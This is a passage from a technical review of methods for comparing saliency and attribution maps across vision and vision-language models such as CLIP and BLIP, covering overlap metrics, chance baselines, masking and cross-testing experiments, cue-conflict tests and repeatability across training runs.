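$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(F_T,\,g(Z))\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid I)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)$$

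Here $g$ is the rest of the image network. The first term keeps the matching score high. The second measures how far $Z$ is from pure noise, so it grows with every feature that $Z$ retains, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one feature, whereas M2IB makes large changes to many features together. The two methods can disagree when several parts of an image would each be enough to match its caption. Suppose CLIP would match "bridge" from a single tower. Every part of the bridge may still have a positive gradient, but the penalty in M2IB favours keeping only the tower. Wang and colleagues found that some maps highlighted only a fraction of a bridge or of the sea, and they suspect that CLIP relies on just a few patterns in those pictures. But they also found that a smaller $\beta$ enlarges the highlighted area, so its size depends partly on a number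 the researcher picks.

The M2IB paper chose its method's settings by replacing the image pixels in the top quarter of each map with an average colour, fine-tuning CLIP on the damaged images, and measuring how much CLIP's loss rose on intact ones. A large rise means the map had highlighted informative pixels. Across 27 combinations of layer, $\beta$ and noise strength, the rise on web photographs ranged from 5.6 to 12.7 percent, and both extremes came from the same layer. In the main test, on other images, the rise was 10.6 percent for M2IB with the best settings, 7.7 percent for GAME and 2.3 percent for Grad-CAM. With poor settings, M2IB would probably have scored below GAME.

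In Zhao and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests, GAME scored higher than M2IB. The two comparisons may disagree because they used different tests, or because of the settings, which Wang and colleagues had tuned for a CLIP version with larger patches. A third comparison matches neither. In *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) measured how well maps overlap with the object that a caption describes, and found M2IB and Grad-ECLIP about level, at 14.2 and 13.5 percent with standard deviations above 2. On a similar measure with other photographs, Zhao and colleagues had found almost twice as much overlap for Grad-ECLIP as for M2IB (0.29 against 0.15). In all three papers, the team's own method came first on most of the paper's image tests.

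Huang and colleagues also point out that M2IB rewards agreement with the caption even when the caption doesn't belong to the image, so it can produce a focused map for text that doesn't fit. A bright region in an M2IB map is therefore poor evidence that the model found a match there. Huang and colleagues' variant estimates how reliable each image-caption pair is and weakens the reward for doubtful ones. Grad-ECLIP did better in one example from Zhao and colleagues, where the word "white" produced no highlight in a photograph of horses that included no white horse.

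M2IB can also skew comparisons between models because its penalty grows with the size of the features, which can be quite different in two networks at the same depth. The same $\beta$ may then penalize CLIP's features more heavily than BLIP's, and BLIP's map would cover a larger area for that reason alone.

### Focused attention and correct answers

For models that generate text, people often use the raw attention weights as the map and treat a tight focus as a sign that the answer is reliable. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested that belief on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, and PaliGemma uses SigLIP's.

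For each answer, they averaged the attention that the answer's tokens gave to the image patches, which yields a share $m_s$ for every patch $s$. They summarised the spread of these shares by the entropy

$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s$$

Attention entropy is 0 if all attention goes to one patch and 6.4 if it is spread evenly over LLaVA's 576 patches. A second measure is the number of separate regions formed by the strongest attention. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with a correct answer was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of regions, and both 95 percent intervals lay within 0.05 of zero. Pooling the three models doesn't seem to have hidden a correlation. On yes-or-no questions about objects, both measures separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as guessing in each model (0.501 to 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

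In one case, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention had very low entropy, forming a single compact region, and it wrongly answered no.

Mann and colleagues then masked the 30 percent of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma; the main text gives no figure for Qwen2-VL. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, repeats these numbers, so it doesn't add independent support.

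The two results are compatible because the correlations measure how concentrated the attention is, not where it falls. Equally concentrated attention has the same entropy whether it falls on the right object or the wrong one. So the study refutes the idea that sharp attention means a trustworthy answer, but it doesn't test whether attention to the right place does. Attention also carries some less visible information about correctness, since a classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached 0.725 on the same scale, compared with 0.956 for one trained on the model's internal state at a single layer.

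The masking result shows that the models depend on something in those patches, but not that they depend on those patches more than on others. Hiding a random 30 percent of the image would probably lower accuracy too, and the main text reports no such control.

The measurements also show how much an attention map depends on the layer. In LLaVA-1.5, attention narrows sharply at the second layer, barely changes for about 28 layers, and spreads out again at the last. PaliGemma's stays broad, and Qwen2-VL's narrows and widens more than once. Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with PaliGemma at a middle layer would therefore show a larger difference in focus than comparing them at the last layer, even though neither model has changed.

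### Measuring how far two maps agree

Researchers need to measure how closely maps agree before they can say that two models' maps differ more than two methods' maps do. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) uses several such measures. The researchers held CLIP's image encoder fixed, gave the name of an object in thirteen languages, and compared each map with the one for English. In the larger of their two models, the highest value on the map was on average 94 percent of the English one. But the highlighted regions for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish overlapped with the English regions much less than those for better-represented languages did, so maps with similar peak values can highlight different places.

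Their first measure that applies directly to a pair of models is the rank correlation. Each map ranks all $n$ patches from highest to lowest, and if $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of patch $i$, then without ties

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the opposite order, and close to 0 for unrelated maps. Another option is to keep only the $k$ highest patches of each map and count how many appear in both. Intersection over union (IoU) divides that count by the number of patches that appear in at least one of the two selections:

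$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

When two maps each select $k$ patches and share $o$ of them, their intersection over union (IoU) is $o/(2k-o)$, which gives the same information as the number of shared patches. When a threshold determines the size of each region, IoU also depends on how many patches each map highlights. If one map highlights 98 patches and the other 20, their IoU can't exceed about 0.20, even if the small region lies entirely inside the large one.

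All of these figures need a chance level, and the definitions from de Curtò and colleagues do not include one. If two maps each highlight 20 random patches on a 14 by 14 grid (196 patches), they will share about 2 on average ($20\times20/196$). They will share five or more in roughly 4 percent of cases, so an overlap of five would already look like real agreement.

Blurring an attribution map, however, merges its top patches into solid blobs, which makes large overlaps more likely by chance than if the patches were scattered at random. Two blocks of four by five patches, placed at random on the grid, share 2.7 patches on average, because blocks can't extend past the edge and so cover the middle more often. They share five or more in 23 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for scattered patches. Enlarging a coarse map has a similar effect. De Curtò and colleagues enlarged their maps to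 224 by 224 pixels, so the smaller model's maps have 50,176 values computed from only 49 patches. A significance test that treated the pixels as independent would show agreement almost everywhere.

A preference for the centre raises agreement further. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and a mapping method may favour the middle regardless of where the subject is. The table gives the expected results for some invented pairs of maps on the same grid.

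| Relation between the two maps | Shared among the top 20 | IoU | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Both rank the central 64 patches above the rest, otherwise unrelated | 6.3 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Both rank the 40 patches of a fish above the rest, otherwise unrelated | 10.0 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Both rank the fish above the rest, but one puts 20 fin patches first and the other 20 body patches | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

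The maps in the second row share only the centre, yet they have the highest rank correlation of any row. The last row is an idealised version of the tench. Its rank correlation is moderate because most of the 196 patches are background and rank low in both maps, but the top-20 count shows no agreement. Both measures are correct, but a study that used only one could present the same two maps as similar or as completely different.

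None of the measures can detect a shared cue, because the maps they compare show only locations.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both maps have to come from the same method, including its layers and other settings, and explain the same type of score, which for CLIP and BLIP is the cosine similarity. Where a setting can't mean the same thing in both models, as with $\beta$ in M2IB, the researcher can at least use the same test to choose its value for each model. Repeating the comparison with a different kind of method, such as occlusion, also helps. If BLIP's map emphasises the fins under both Grad-ECLIP and occlusion, a quirk of one method is less likely to be the cause.

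The comparison should also match resolution, preferably by using versions of the two models with the same input size and patch width. Averaging a map of 576 patches down to a coarser grid makes it possible to compute its overlap with a map of 196, but the first model still received a more detailed image.

The method then has to pass a faithfulness check on each model separately. Zhao and colleagues report deletion and insertion results for CLIP but none for BLIP, so Grad-ECLIP may well be less faithful to BLIP, which could account for some of the difference over the tench. The check should compare each map with a random order of pixels and, if the map is blurred, also with randomly placed blobs of the same size. A more basic test replaces the model's weights with random numbers. Wang and colleagues did this for CLIP, and the M2IB maps changed, as they should. An edge detector would fail this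 test because its output depends only on the picture, even though it can look like a sensible map.

Comparing CLIP's map of one photograph with BLIP's map of another gives the chance level of agreement. This keeps the blur and the preference for the centre but removes any similarity that comes from using the same image. To test whether the models agree on parts of an object, the same calculation must be limited to the area inside the object's outline. Otherwise, the 10 shared patches in the third row of the table will be mistaken for agreement about the fish.

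The other end of the scale is a ceiling, set by comparing copies of one model that differ only in their random starting point. Suppose unrelated photographs give an overlap of 6 patches out of 20, two copies of CLIP give 11, and CLIP and BLIP give 10. Then CLIP and BLIP reach $(10-6)/(11-6)$, or 80 percent, of the agreement one could hope for, and they barely differ by this measure. If the ceiling were 18, the same 10 patches would be only a third of the way from 6 to the ceiling.

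## Experiments that alter the image

Even a fair comparison of two maps shows only whether they highlight the same places. Each model might also recognise the tench from the part that the other's map highlights, CLIP from the fins and BLIP from the body. To test this, researchers alter the image and run the models again. They mask regions to see whether a model can recognise the object without them, or change a property such as texture or background to see whether the model depends on it. Most masking studies that compare models used image classifiers, so their results apply to vision-language models only by analogy.

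### Testing one model on another model's map

Cross-testing means masking an image according to one model's map and measuring how another model responds. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used it on 19 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. For each of 5,000 photographs, they drew a map with one network, using a method that searches for the regions with the greatest effect on its confidence. They then used that map for an insertion test on a second network, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. The insertion score $s$ is the second network's average confidence in the class. Some networks are more confident than others in general, so the team rescaled it:

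$$\bar s=\frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

Here $t$ is the second network's average confidence on intact photographs, and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. A score of 0 means that the network was no more confident, on average, during the restoration than with the fully blurred photograph, and a score of 1 means that it was as confident as with the intact one.

The table gives the scores for five of the networks. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are older convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers.

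| Map from | Tested on VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| DeiT-S | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.01 |

The three newer networks score around 0.8 on each other's maps, compared with 0.94 or more on their own. The parts of the image that matter most to one network are largely enough for the others, which suggests that they share much of their evidence. It is hard to say how much, because the average includes the late steps, when most of the object is visible whatever the order, and the team reports no score for a random map, which can be surprisingly high. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that masks optimised on one network keep most of their effect on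 another, but in the same test a random map scored 43.9 percent, compared with only 28.1 percent for integrated gradients, an established mapping method.

The scores also depend on which network supplies the maps. ConvNeXt-T reaches 0.82 with VGG19's maps, but VGG19 reaches only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features and that the newer networks probably use most of these as well. Alternatively, VGG19 may do poorly on any partly restored image. When the team used a plain canvas instead of a blurred copy, the two scores fell to 0.71 and 0.32, and VGG19's score with its own maps fell from 0.94 to 0.62. Poor tolerance of masking therefore explains some but not all of the low scores, since VGG19 still did about twice as well with its own maps as with ConvNeXt-T's. In the same test, ConvNeXt-T did slightly better with VGG19's maps than with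 its own (0.71 against 0.68), so the score clearly isn't the percentage of evidence that two networks share.

Among the 19 networks, those of similar design tended to do well on each other's maps. When the team plotted the networks by their scores, older convolutional networks, newer ones, the ConvNeXt family and the transformers formed separate clusters. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network lay closer to the convolutional networks than other transformers did. But these are averages, and on many individual photographs all the networks relied on similar regions. Averaging the outputs of a ConvNeXt, a Swin and a ResNet raised accuracy to 82.9 percent, from 82.1 for the best of the three. This gain is consistent with the networks sometimes using different evidence, although averaging networks usually helps a little anyway.

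### The smallest set of pixels that is enough

A minimal sufficient pixel set is an approximately smallest set of pixels that still yields a model's original classification when the rest is masked. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) computes such sets for 15 ImageNet classifiers from five families, on 1,000 photographs. The program cuts a photograph into four parts, covers every combination of parts with a constant value, and records which combinations keep the original classification. It then divides the successful parts further and repeats the test. After 20 rounds, each starting from a different random cut, every pixel has a score for its role in preserving the classification. The program then adds pixels to an empty canvas, highest score first, until the classifier produces the original classification.

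The sets differed greatly in size. On photographs that the classifier got right, they covered 5.2 percent of the image on average for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and 22.4 percent for Inception V4, an older convolutional network. To compare locations, Kelly and colleagues took the best model of each family and computed the Dice coefficient, a close relative of intersection over union:

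$$D=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The averages ranged from 0.14 for EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 for ViT Large and a ConvNeXt. The team concluded that the models' sets are not concentrated on the same pixels.

But a difference in size limits the Dice coefficient, just as it limits intersection over union. Suppose the sets cover fractions $a$ and $b$ of the image, with $a < b$. If the small set lies entirely inside the large one, the coefficient is $2a/(a+b)$. If both consist of randomly scattered pixels, they share a fraction $ab$ of the image, and the coefficient is $2ab/(a+b)$. The table applies both formulas to the average areas.

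| Pair | Average areas | Dice by chance | Dice reported | Dice if fully nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant and Inception V4 | 5.2% and 22.4% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ViT Large and Inception V4 | 9.8% and 22.4% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| EVA Giant and ViT Large | 5.2% and 9.8% | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The lowest reported figure corresponds to about 37 percent of EVA Giant's pixels lying inside Inception V4's set, compared with 22 percent expected by chance. A similar share lies inside ViT Large's set, which covers less than half as much of the image, so that overlap is much further above chance. These figures are rough because they combine averages over many photographs, and clumped pixels or a preference for the centre would raise the chance level. Still, all three pairs are closer to chance than to having one set entirely inside the other.

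Two models whose sets barely overlap may still be able to classify a photograph from each other's pixels, because a photograph usually contains several sufficient sets. Jiang and colleagues divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups that kept at least 90 percent of a network's confidence. Depending on the network, they found an average of 7 to 13 groups per photograph, with five to nine patches each. Kelly and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked set for each model, so two classifiers with exactly the same sufficient sets could get a Dice coefficient of zero if they ranked them differently. In one photograph of a seashell, ResNet-152's set shared no pixels with another model's, but Kelly and colleagues did not test whether either model could classify the photograph from the other's set.

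The networks also respond differently when part of a sufficient group is missing. For Swin-T, an average of 7,268 smaller combinations per photograph still kept half of the confidence, compared with 297 for ResNet-50, a difference that depends largely on the normalisation layers. Hiding one highlighted region may therefore barely affect one model but change another's answer, even if both use that region.

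Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested whether the pixels one model needs to classify a picture are also enough for another model. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and kept only the 5 percent of pixels that best preserved a network's answer, or about 51 pixels per picture. The network still classified 94.8 percent of the pictures correctly. A second network with the same design and training data, but a different random start, classified 25.8 percent of them correctly. Networks of two other designs classified 29.2 and 27.5 percent correctly. Random guessing would give 10 percent. So when one model's pixels don't work for another, that is not evidence that the models differ in design or training data.

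Carter and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the cross-testing scores near 0.8 because the two studies kept very different parts of the image. A search over single pixels can find patterns that happen to work for one network but look like noise to people. Jiang and colleagues' maps had only 28 by 28 values, so they restored coherent pieces of the object, and those pieces usually worked for other networks too.

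### Masked images are unlike photographs

A few patches of a fish on a grey canvas differ from the photographs a classifier was trained on, and its output may depend on the canvas as well as the fish. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their masked images are unlike the training data, and they interpret a small pixel set as a sign that a model is robust to such images. The difference in size between EVA Giant's sets and Inception V4's may therefore have little to do with how much of an intact photograph each model uses.

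Depending on what fills the masked pixels, the minimal pixel set can even lie entirely outside the object. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, computed minimal pixel sets for a photograph of an ibex with four different fillings. EfficientNet-V2 classified all four masked images as "ibex", although none contained any part of the animal.

Their remedy is to switch off part of the network instead of filling in the masked pixels. The method tracks which positions in each layer receive input only from masked pixels and sets them to zero, so no filling value can influence the answer. On three convolutional classifiers, sets found with different fillings had a Dice overlap of 0.56 to 0.78 with one another, but of at most 0.47 with the sets from the new method. How pixels are hidden can therefore change the result for a single model almost as much as switching models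 did in Kelly and colleagues' comparison, though the two studies used different classifiers and photographs.

The sets from the new method also transferred to other classifiers up to 22 percent better, so some apparent disagreement between models comes from the masking. But when Chanchal and colleagues pasted these sets into photographs of other things, only about 20 percent still produced the original answer at the strictest confidence setting.

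The method works only for convolutional networks so far. Agarwal and colleagues do something similar for CLIP by blocking attention to a group of patches. Their maps did better than Grad-ECLIP's in the deletion test on ImageNet (0.18 against 0.25; lower is better), which suggests that removing patches cleanly doesn't make the maps less faithful.

### Images with conflicting cues

Masking can show that CLIP relies on a banana's yellow surface to recognise it, but not whether the colour or the texture matters. To separate these cues, researchers build images in which each cue supports a different answer.

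In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) did this for seven pairs or triples of cues. They tested 15 open vision-language models from the Gemma-4, InternVL3.5 and Qwen families. One test partly covers a picture of one object with a picture of another. A second combines the coarse light and dark areas of one photograph with the fine detail of a different one. A third prints the name of one object over a picture of another. The question was always "Which option best describes the image?", with 16 object names to choose from. Most tests used 1,680 images, and people answered the same questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the first cue, among those that followed either cue.

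| First cue against second cue | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left picture against right | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Top picture against bottom | 50.5 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 62.3 |
| Front picture against the one behind | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| Coarse areas against fine detail | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Object against printed word | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 |

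The models had no common profile. Gemma-4-12B favoured the top picture and fine detail, while InternVL3.5-8B favoured the bottom picture and coarse areas. All 15 models favoured the front picture, but only slightly. Preferences varied with model size as well as family. The smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object over the printed word in 29.4 percent of cases and the largest in 96.5 percent, a wider range than across the three models in the table.

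On most images, the models put nearly all their probability on one of the cues, so a figure close to 50 percent doesn't mean that a model split its probability evenly on each image. Qwen3.5-9B's 52.9 percent for the front picture combines many confident answers for the front with almost as many for the back. Even for a single pair of cues, we can't predict well from one image which cue the model will use on the next.

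Changing the question can also reverse a model's preference. Gemma-4-12B chose the printed word in 6.6 percent of cases when asked the neutral question, but in 98.7 percent when the prompt asked for the text. Changing the prompt hardly affected how often models followed a particular colour channel.

Gavrikov and colleagues then trained simple linear classifiers on each layer of the models to identify each cue. For objects and printed words, the classifiers were almost perfect in at least one layer of every model. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-4-12B therefore both encode the object and the word, yet they differ by 37 percentage points in how often they answer with the object. This shows that models can use cues differently even when they encode the same ones. That may not hold for every cue, since the classifiers reached at most 72 percent for coarse areas and fine detail.

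### Shape against texture

The best-known cue test uses a style-transfer program to paint the texture of one object over the shape of another. If a model names the shape $n_s$ times and the texture $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found serious problems with this test. In one test image, a keyboard covered in elephant skin is unrecognisable. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Shape bias is a ratio, so it hides how well a model recognises either cue. A model that names 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same shape bias as one that names 80 percent and 20 percent. The test also ignores answers outside a short list of classes.

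The team built 6,000 cleaner images with 20 classes that have either a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, or a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry. They scored each cue by the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all of a model's possible answers:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}$$

On these images, three versions of OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP) preferred shape, as did the DINOv2 models, which learn from images without text. On the old test, only one of the three OpenCLIP models had shown a significant preference. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, so the common view that such networks rely mainly on texture may be due in large part to the images used to test them.

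CLIP and an image-only model can therefore share a preference for shape. The result applies to CLIP's image encoder with a newly trained classifier, not to CLIP's image-text matching score. Recognising an isolated cue is also a different task from choosing between cues in an ordinary photograph.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) shows how sensitive the older shape-bias score is to the background. Removing the background texture without changing the object raised the score of ordinary networks about as much as special training had.

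The broadest results for vision-language models still come from the old test. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured shape biases of 52.9 to 73.8 percent in models that answered questions about the images. CLIP's large ViT-L/14 version scored about 60 percent, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 22 percent, and people scored 96 percent. Given the flaws that Kim and colleagues describe, differences of a few points between models mean little.

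The cue test closest to BLIP is the 2024 study's comparison of two versions of InstructBLIP, a later generative model in the BLIP line. Both use the same CLIP-style image encoder but different language models. With Vicuna, the shape bias was 7.4 points higher than the encoder's own, while with FLAN-T5 the difference was only 1.8 points and not statistically significant. So the components after the image encoder can apparently change which cue determines the answer. BLIP's matching head also comes after the image encoder, so the head's score could depend on different cues from BLIP's cosine similarity.

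### Changed backgrounds

Tests with new backgrounds use images closer to ordinary photographs. Researchers usually compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds and attribute any drop to reliance on the background. Agarwal and colleagues checked this assumption with CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set with less typical backgrounds. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. According to their maps, however, the background was mainly responsible for only 6.2 percent of the errors in the easy set and 7.3 percent in the hard set. Errors due mainly to the background therefore rose from 2.0 percent of the easy photographs to 3.4 percent of the hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar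 and a cheetah.

In images edited for the study, shrinking the object sharply increased the share of errors that depended on the background and changed the ranking of the models.

| Model | Background errors, normal size | Background errors, smaller object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| CLIP trained on DataComp, ViT-B/32 | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/32 | 36.0% | 45.7% |

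SigLIP 2 seems to depend most on the background when the object is at normal size, but the DataComp model seems to do so when the object is small. Comparisons of how much models rely on the background therefore need to specify the object's size. Changing the viewpoint had a different effect. It cut the accuracy of a larger DataComp model from 62.2 to 30.3 percent, but the model's share of background errors barely changed (15.7 to 17.1 percent). Accuracy alone would have suggested a strong reliance on the background in both cases.

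The errors are sorted using the maps, so any mistakes in the maps carry over to the sorting. A direct test would be to replace the background of each misclassified image and check whether the wrong answer changes.

### Image pairs that CLIP barely separates

Another approach is to find pairs of photographs that one model encodes almost identically and another encodes very differently. According to *un²CLIP* (2025), the standard collection contains 135 pairs that are close together for the original CLIP and far apart for DINOv2. It has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference, including orientation, number, colour and viewpoint. A model passes a pair only if it matches both photographs to their correct captions, so guessing between the two captions for each photograph would succeed a quarter of the time.

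These pairs prove that CLIP and DINOv2 encode some images differently. They can't show how common this is, because the collectors selected pairs that CLIP barely separates and DINOv2 places far apart. A fair comparison would need an equally thorough search for pairs with the opposite pattern.

CLIP also struggles with fine detail outside this collection. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ in the one detail that decides the answer to a question. People reliably detect the differences, but CLIP's embeddings of the two images in a pair have an average cosine similarity of 0.95. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), which examines why vision-language models miss such details, found that CLIP's early layers mainly encode colours and simple patterns, its middle layers objects, and its later layers whole scenes. Some detail may therefore be lost between the early and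 later layers.

Two image vectors can be very similar and still encode the detail that distinguishes the images. Vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.95 are 0.32 apart ($\sqrt{2-2\times0.95}$), which may be enough for a classifier to separate them. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors could detect a red sphere among objects that shared only its colour or only its shape. CLIP's own matching of captions to the same images stayed at chance. CLIP can therefore fail on a pair because the comparison with the text doesn't use a detail that its image vector contains.

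### How to cross-test CLIP and BLIP

No published study appears to have run cross-testing on CLIP and BLIP. Zhao and colleagues drew maps for both models with one method and had a deletion and insertion test for CLIP. They would still have needed to reveal a photograph in the order given by CLIP's map and measure BLIP's response, then do the reverse.

The test would need a few thousand photographs that both models match to the correct caption. At each masking step, both models would choose from the same list of captions, and the researchers would record each model's accuracy. This avoids comparing a CLIP cosine similarity with a BLIP probability. The two models should also have the same patch grid, because otherwise a mask that follows one model's patches would cut through the other's.

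Let $s_{A\to B}$ be model $B$'s average accuracy as the pixels appear in the order of model $A$'s map. The control $c$ is again a map of an unrelated photograph, drawn with model $A$. The result for the pair is then

$$R_{A\to B}=\frac{s_{A\to B}-s_{c\to B}}{s_{B\to B}-s_{c\to B}}$$

$R$ is 0 if the other model's map is no better than the control, and 1 if it is as good as the model's own. Suppose CLIP scores 0.80 with its own maps, 0.74 with BLIP's and 0.50 with the control, while BLIP scores 0.85 with its own, 0.65 with CLIP's and 0.55 with the control. Then $R$ is 0.8 from BLIP to CLIP, but 0.33 from CLIP to BLIP. BLIP's maps would reveal early on most of what CLIP needs, while CLIP's maps would often leave out something BLIP needs. The researchers would have to repeat the test with another filling, and with two copies of CLIP trained from different random starts, before attributing this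 difference to the models.

Cross-testing has an advantage over Grad-ECLIP because it needs only a model's output. It can therefore include BLIP's matching head, using an occlusion map instead of a gradient-based one. Testing the head on maps made for BLIP's cosine score would show how much two scores within one model differ, which gives a baseline for judging the difference between BLIP and CLIP.

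Four altered images of the tench could test whether the models need the fins or the body to recognise it. One would show only the fins, one only the body, one everything except the fins, and one everything except the body. If both models still name the fish in all four, each region is sufficient and neither is necessary, and the two maps differ only in emphasis. If CLIP fails whenever the body is hidden, the researchers could recolour the body or scramble its scales to find out which cue CLIP uses there.

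## Experiments that alter the training

Altered images can show which parts of a photograph two trained models rely on, but not why those parts differ. CLIP and BLIP differ in several ways, and chance also affected the training of each. To separate these causes, researchers train models that differ in only one way and compare their maps. The smallest possible change is to retrain the same model with different random numbers, which gives a baseline for judging the effects of all other changes.

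### The same model with a different random start

Chance enters training at several points. The network's weights start at random values, the training images arrive in random order, and a technique called dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step. One recipe can therefore produce many different networks with almost the same accuracy. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance on a task is within a stated tolerance of the best. (The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.) If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on test data, $L^*$ the lowest error in the family of models $\mathcal F$, and $\epsilon$ the tolerance, then

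$$R_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F : L(f)\le L^*+\epsilon\}$$

If the best model classifies 87 percent of pictures correctly and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model that classifies at least 86 percent correctly.

Nobody can list every member of a neural network's Rashomon set, so Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and kept those that performed within a set tolerance of the best in their pool. In one pool, only the initial weights varied, in another only the order of the data, in a third only the dropout, and in a fourth all three. With five datasets and four batch sizes, this came to 8,000 networks. For the two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-20, a small convolutional classifier.

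They compared maps only when two networks predicted the same class for the same input, so different predictions can't explain the differences between maps. Their measure, top-$k$ overlap, is the share of the $k$ highest-valued features that two maps have in common.

On the three datasets without photographs, networks with different initial weights generally overlapped least, while networks that differed only in data order or dropout overlapped more. This difference was smaller on the image datasets, so fixing an image classifier's initial weights may do little to make its map repeatable if the order of the data still changes. Stricter tolerances hardly helped either, since on images, networks within 0.1 percentage points of the best overlapped about as much as networks within 3 points.

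Networks with similar accuracy also gave different answers. The accuracies in each CIFAR-10 pool had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, yet for up to about half of the test pictures, at least two networks in the Rashomon set predicted different classes. This share can be high even when most networks agree, because a picture counts if just one of as many as 100 networks differs from the rest.

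Apicella and colleagues can't say why the separation is weaker on images, because they used a different type of network for the other datasets. They suggest, among other explanations, that two maps may agree by accident more easily on CIFAR-10, where the top 10 percent is about 307 values. But the expected chance overlap is 10 percent however many features there are, so similar values in neighbouring pixels are a more likely cause. They also warn that their pools contain only networks that their training procedure can produce, that the networks are small, and that the results depend on the mapping method and the measure of overlap.

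### Repeatability on chest X-rays

Medical researchers have tested repeatability on larger classifiers, since a doctor might rely on a map to find the disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two copies of InceptionV3 to detect a collapsed lung and two to detect pneumonia, as well as a network of another design, DenseNet121, for each task. They drew maps with eight methods and compared them by structural similarity, which combines brightness, contrast and structure into a number from 0 (no similarity in structure) to 1 (identical). The table gives the methods with the highest and lowest average similarity.

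| Networks compared | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, two copies of InceptionV3 | 0.64 (XRAI) | 0.18 (SmoothGrad) |
| Collapsed lung, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.49 (XRAI) | 0.17 (plain gradient) |
| Pneumonia, two copies of InceptionV3 | 0.84 (XRAI) | 0.27 (SmoothGrad) |
| Pneumonia, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.75 (XRAI) | 0.18 (SmoothGrad) |

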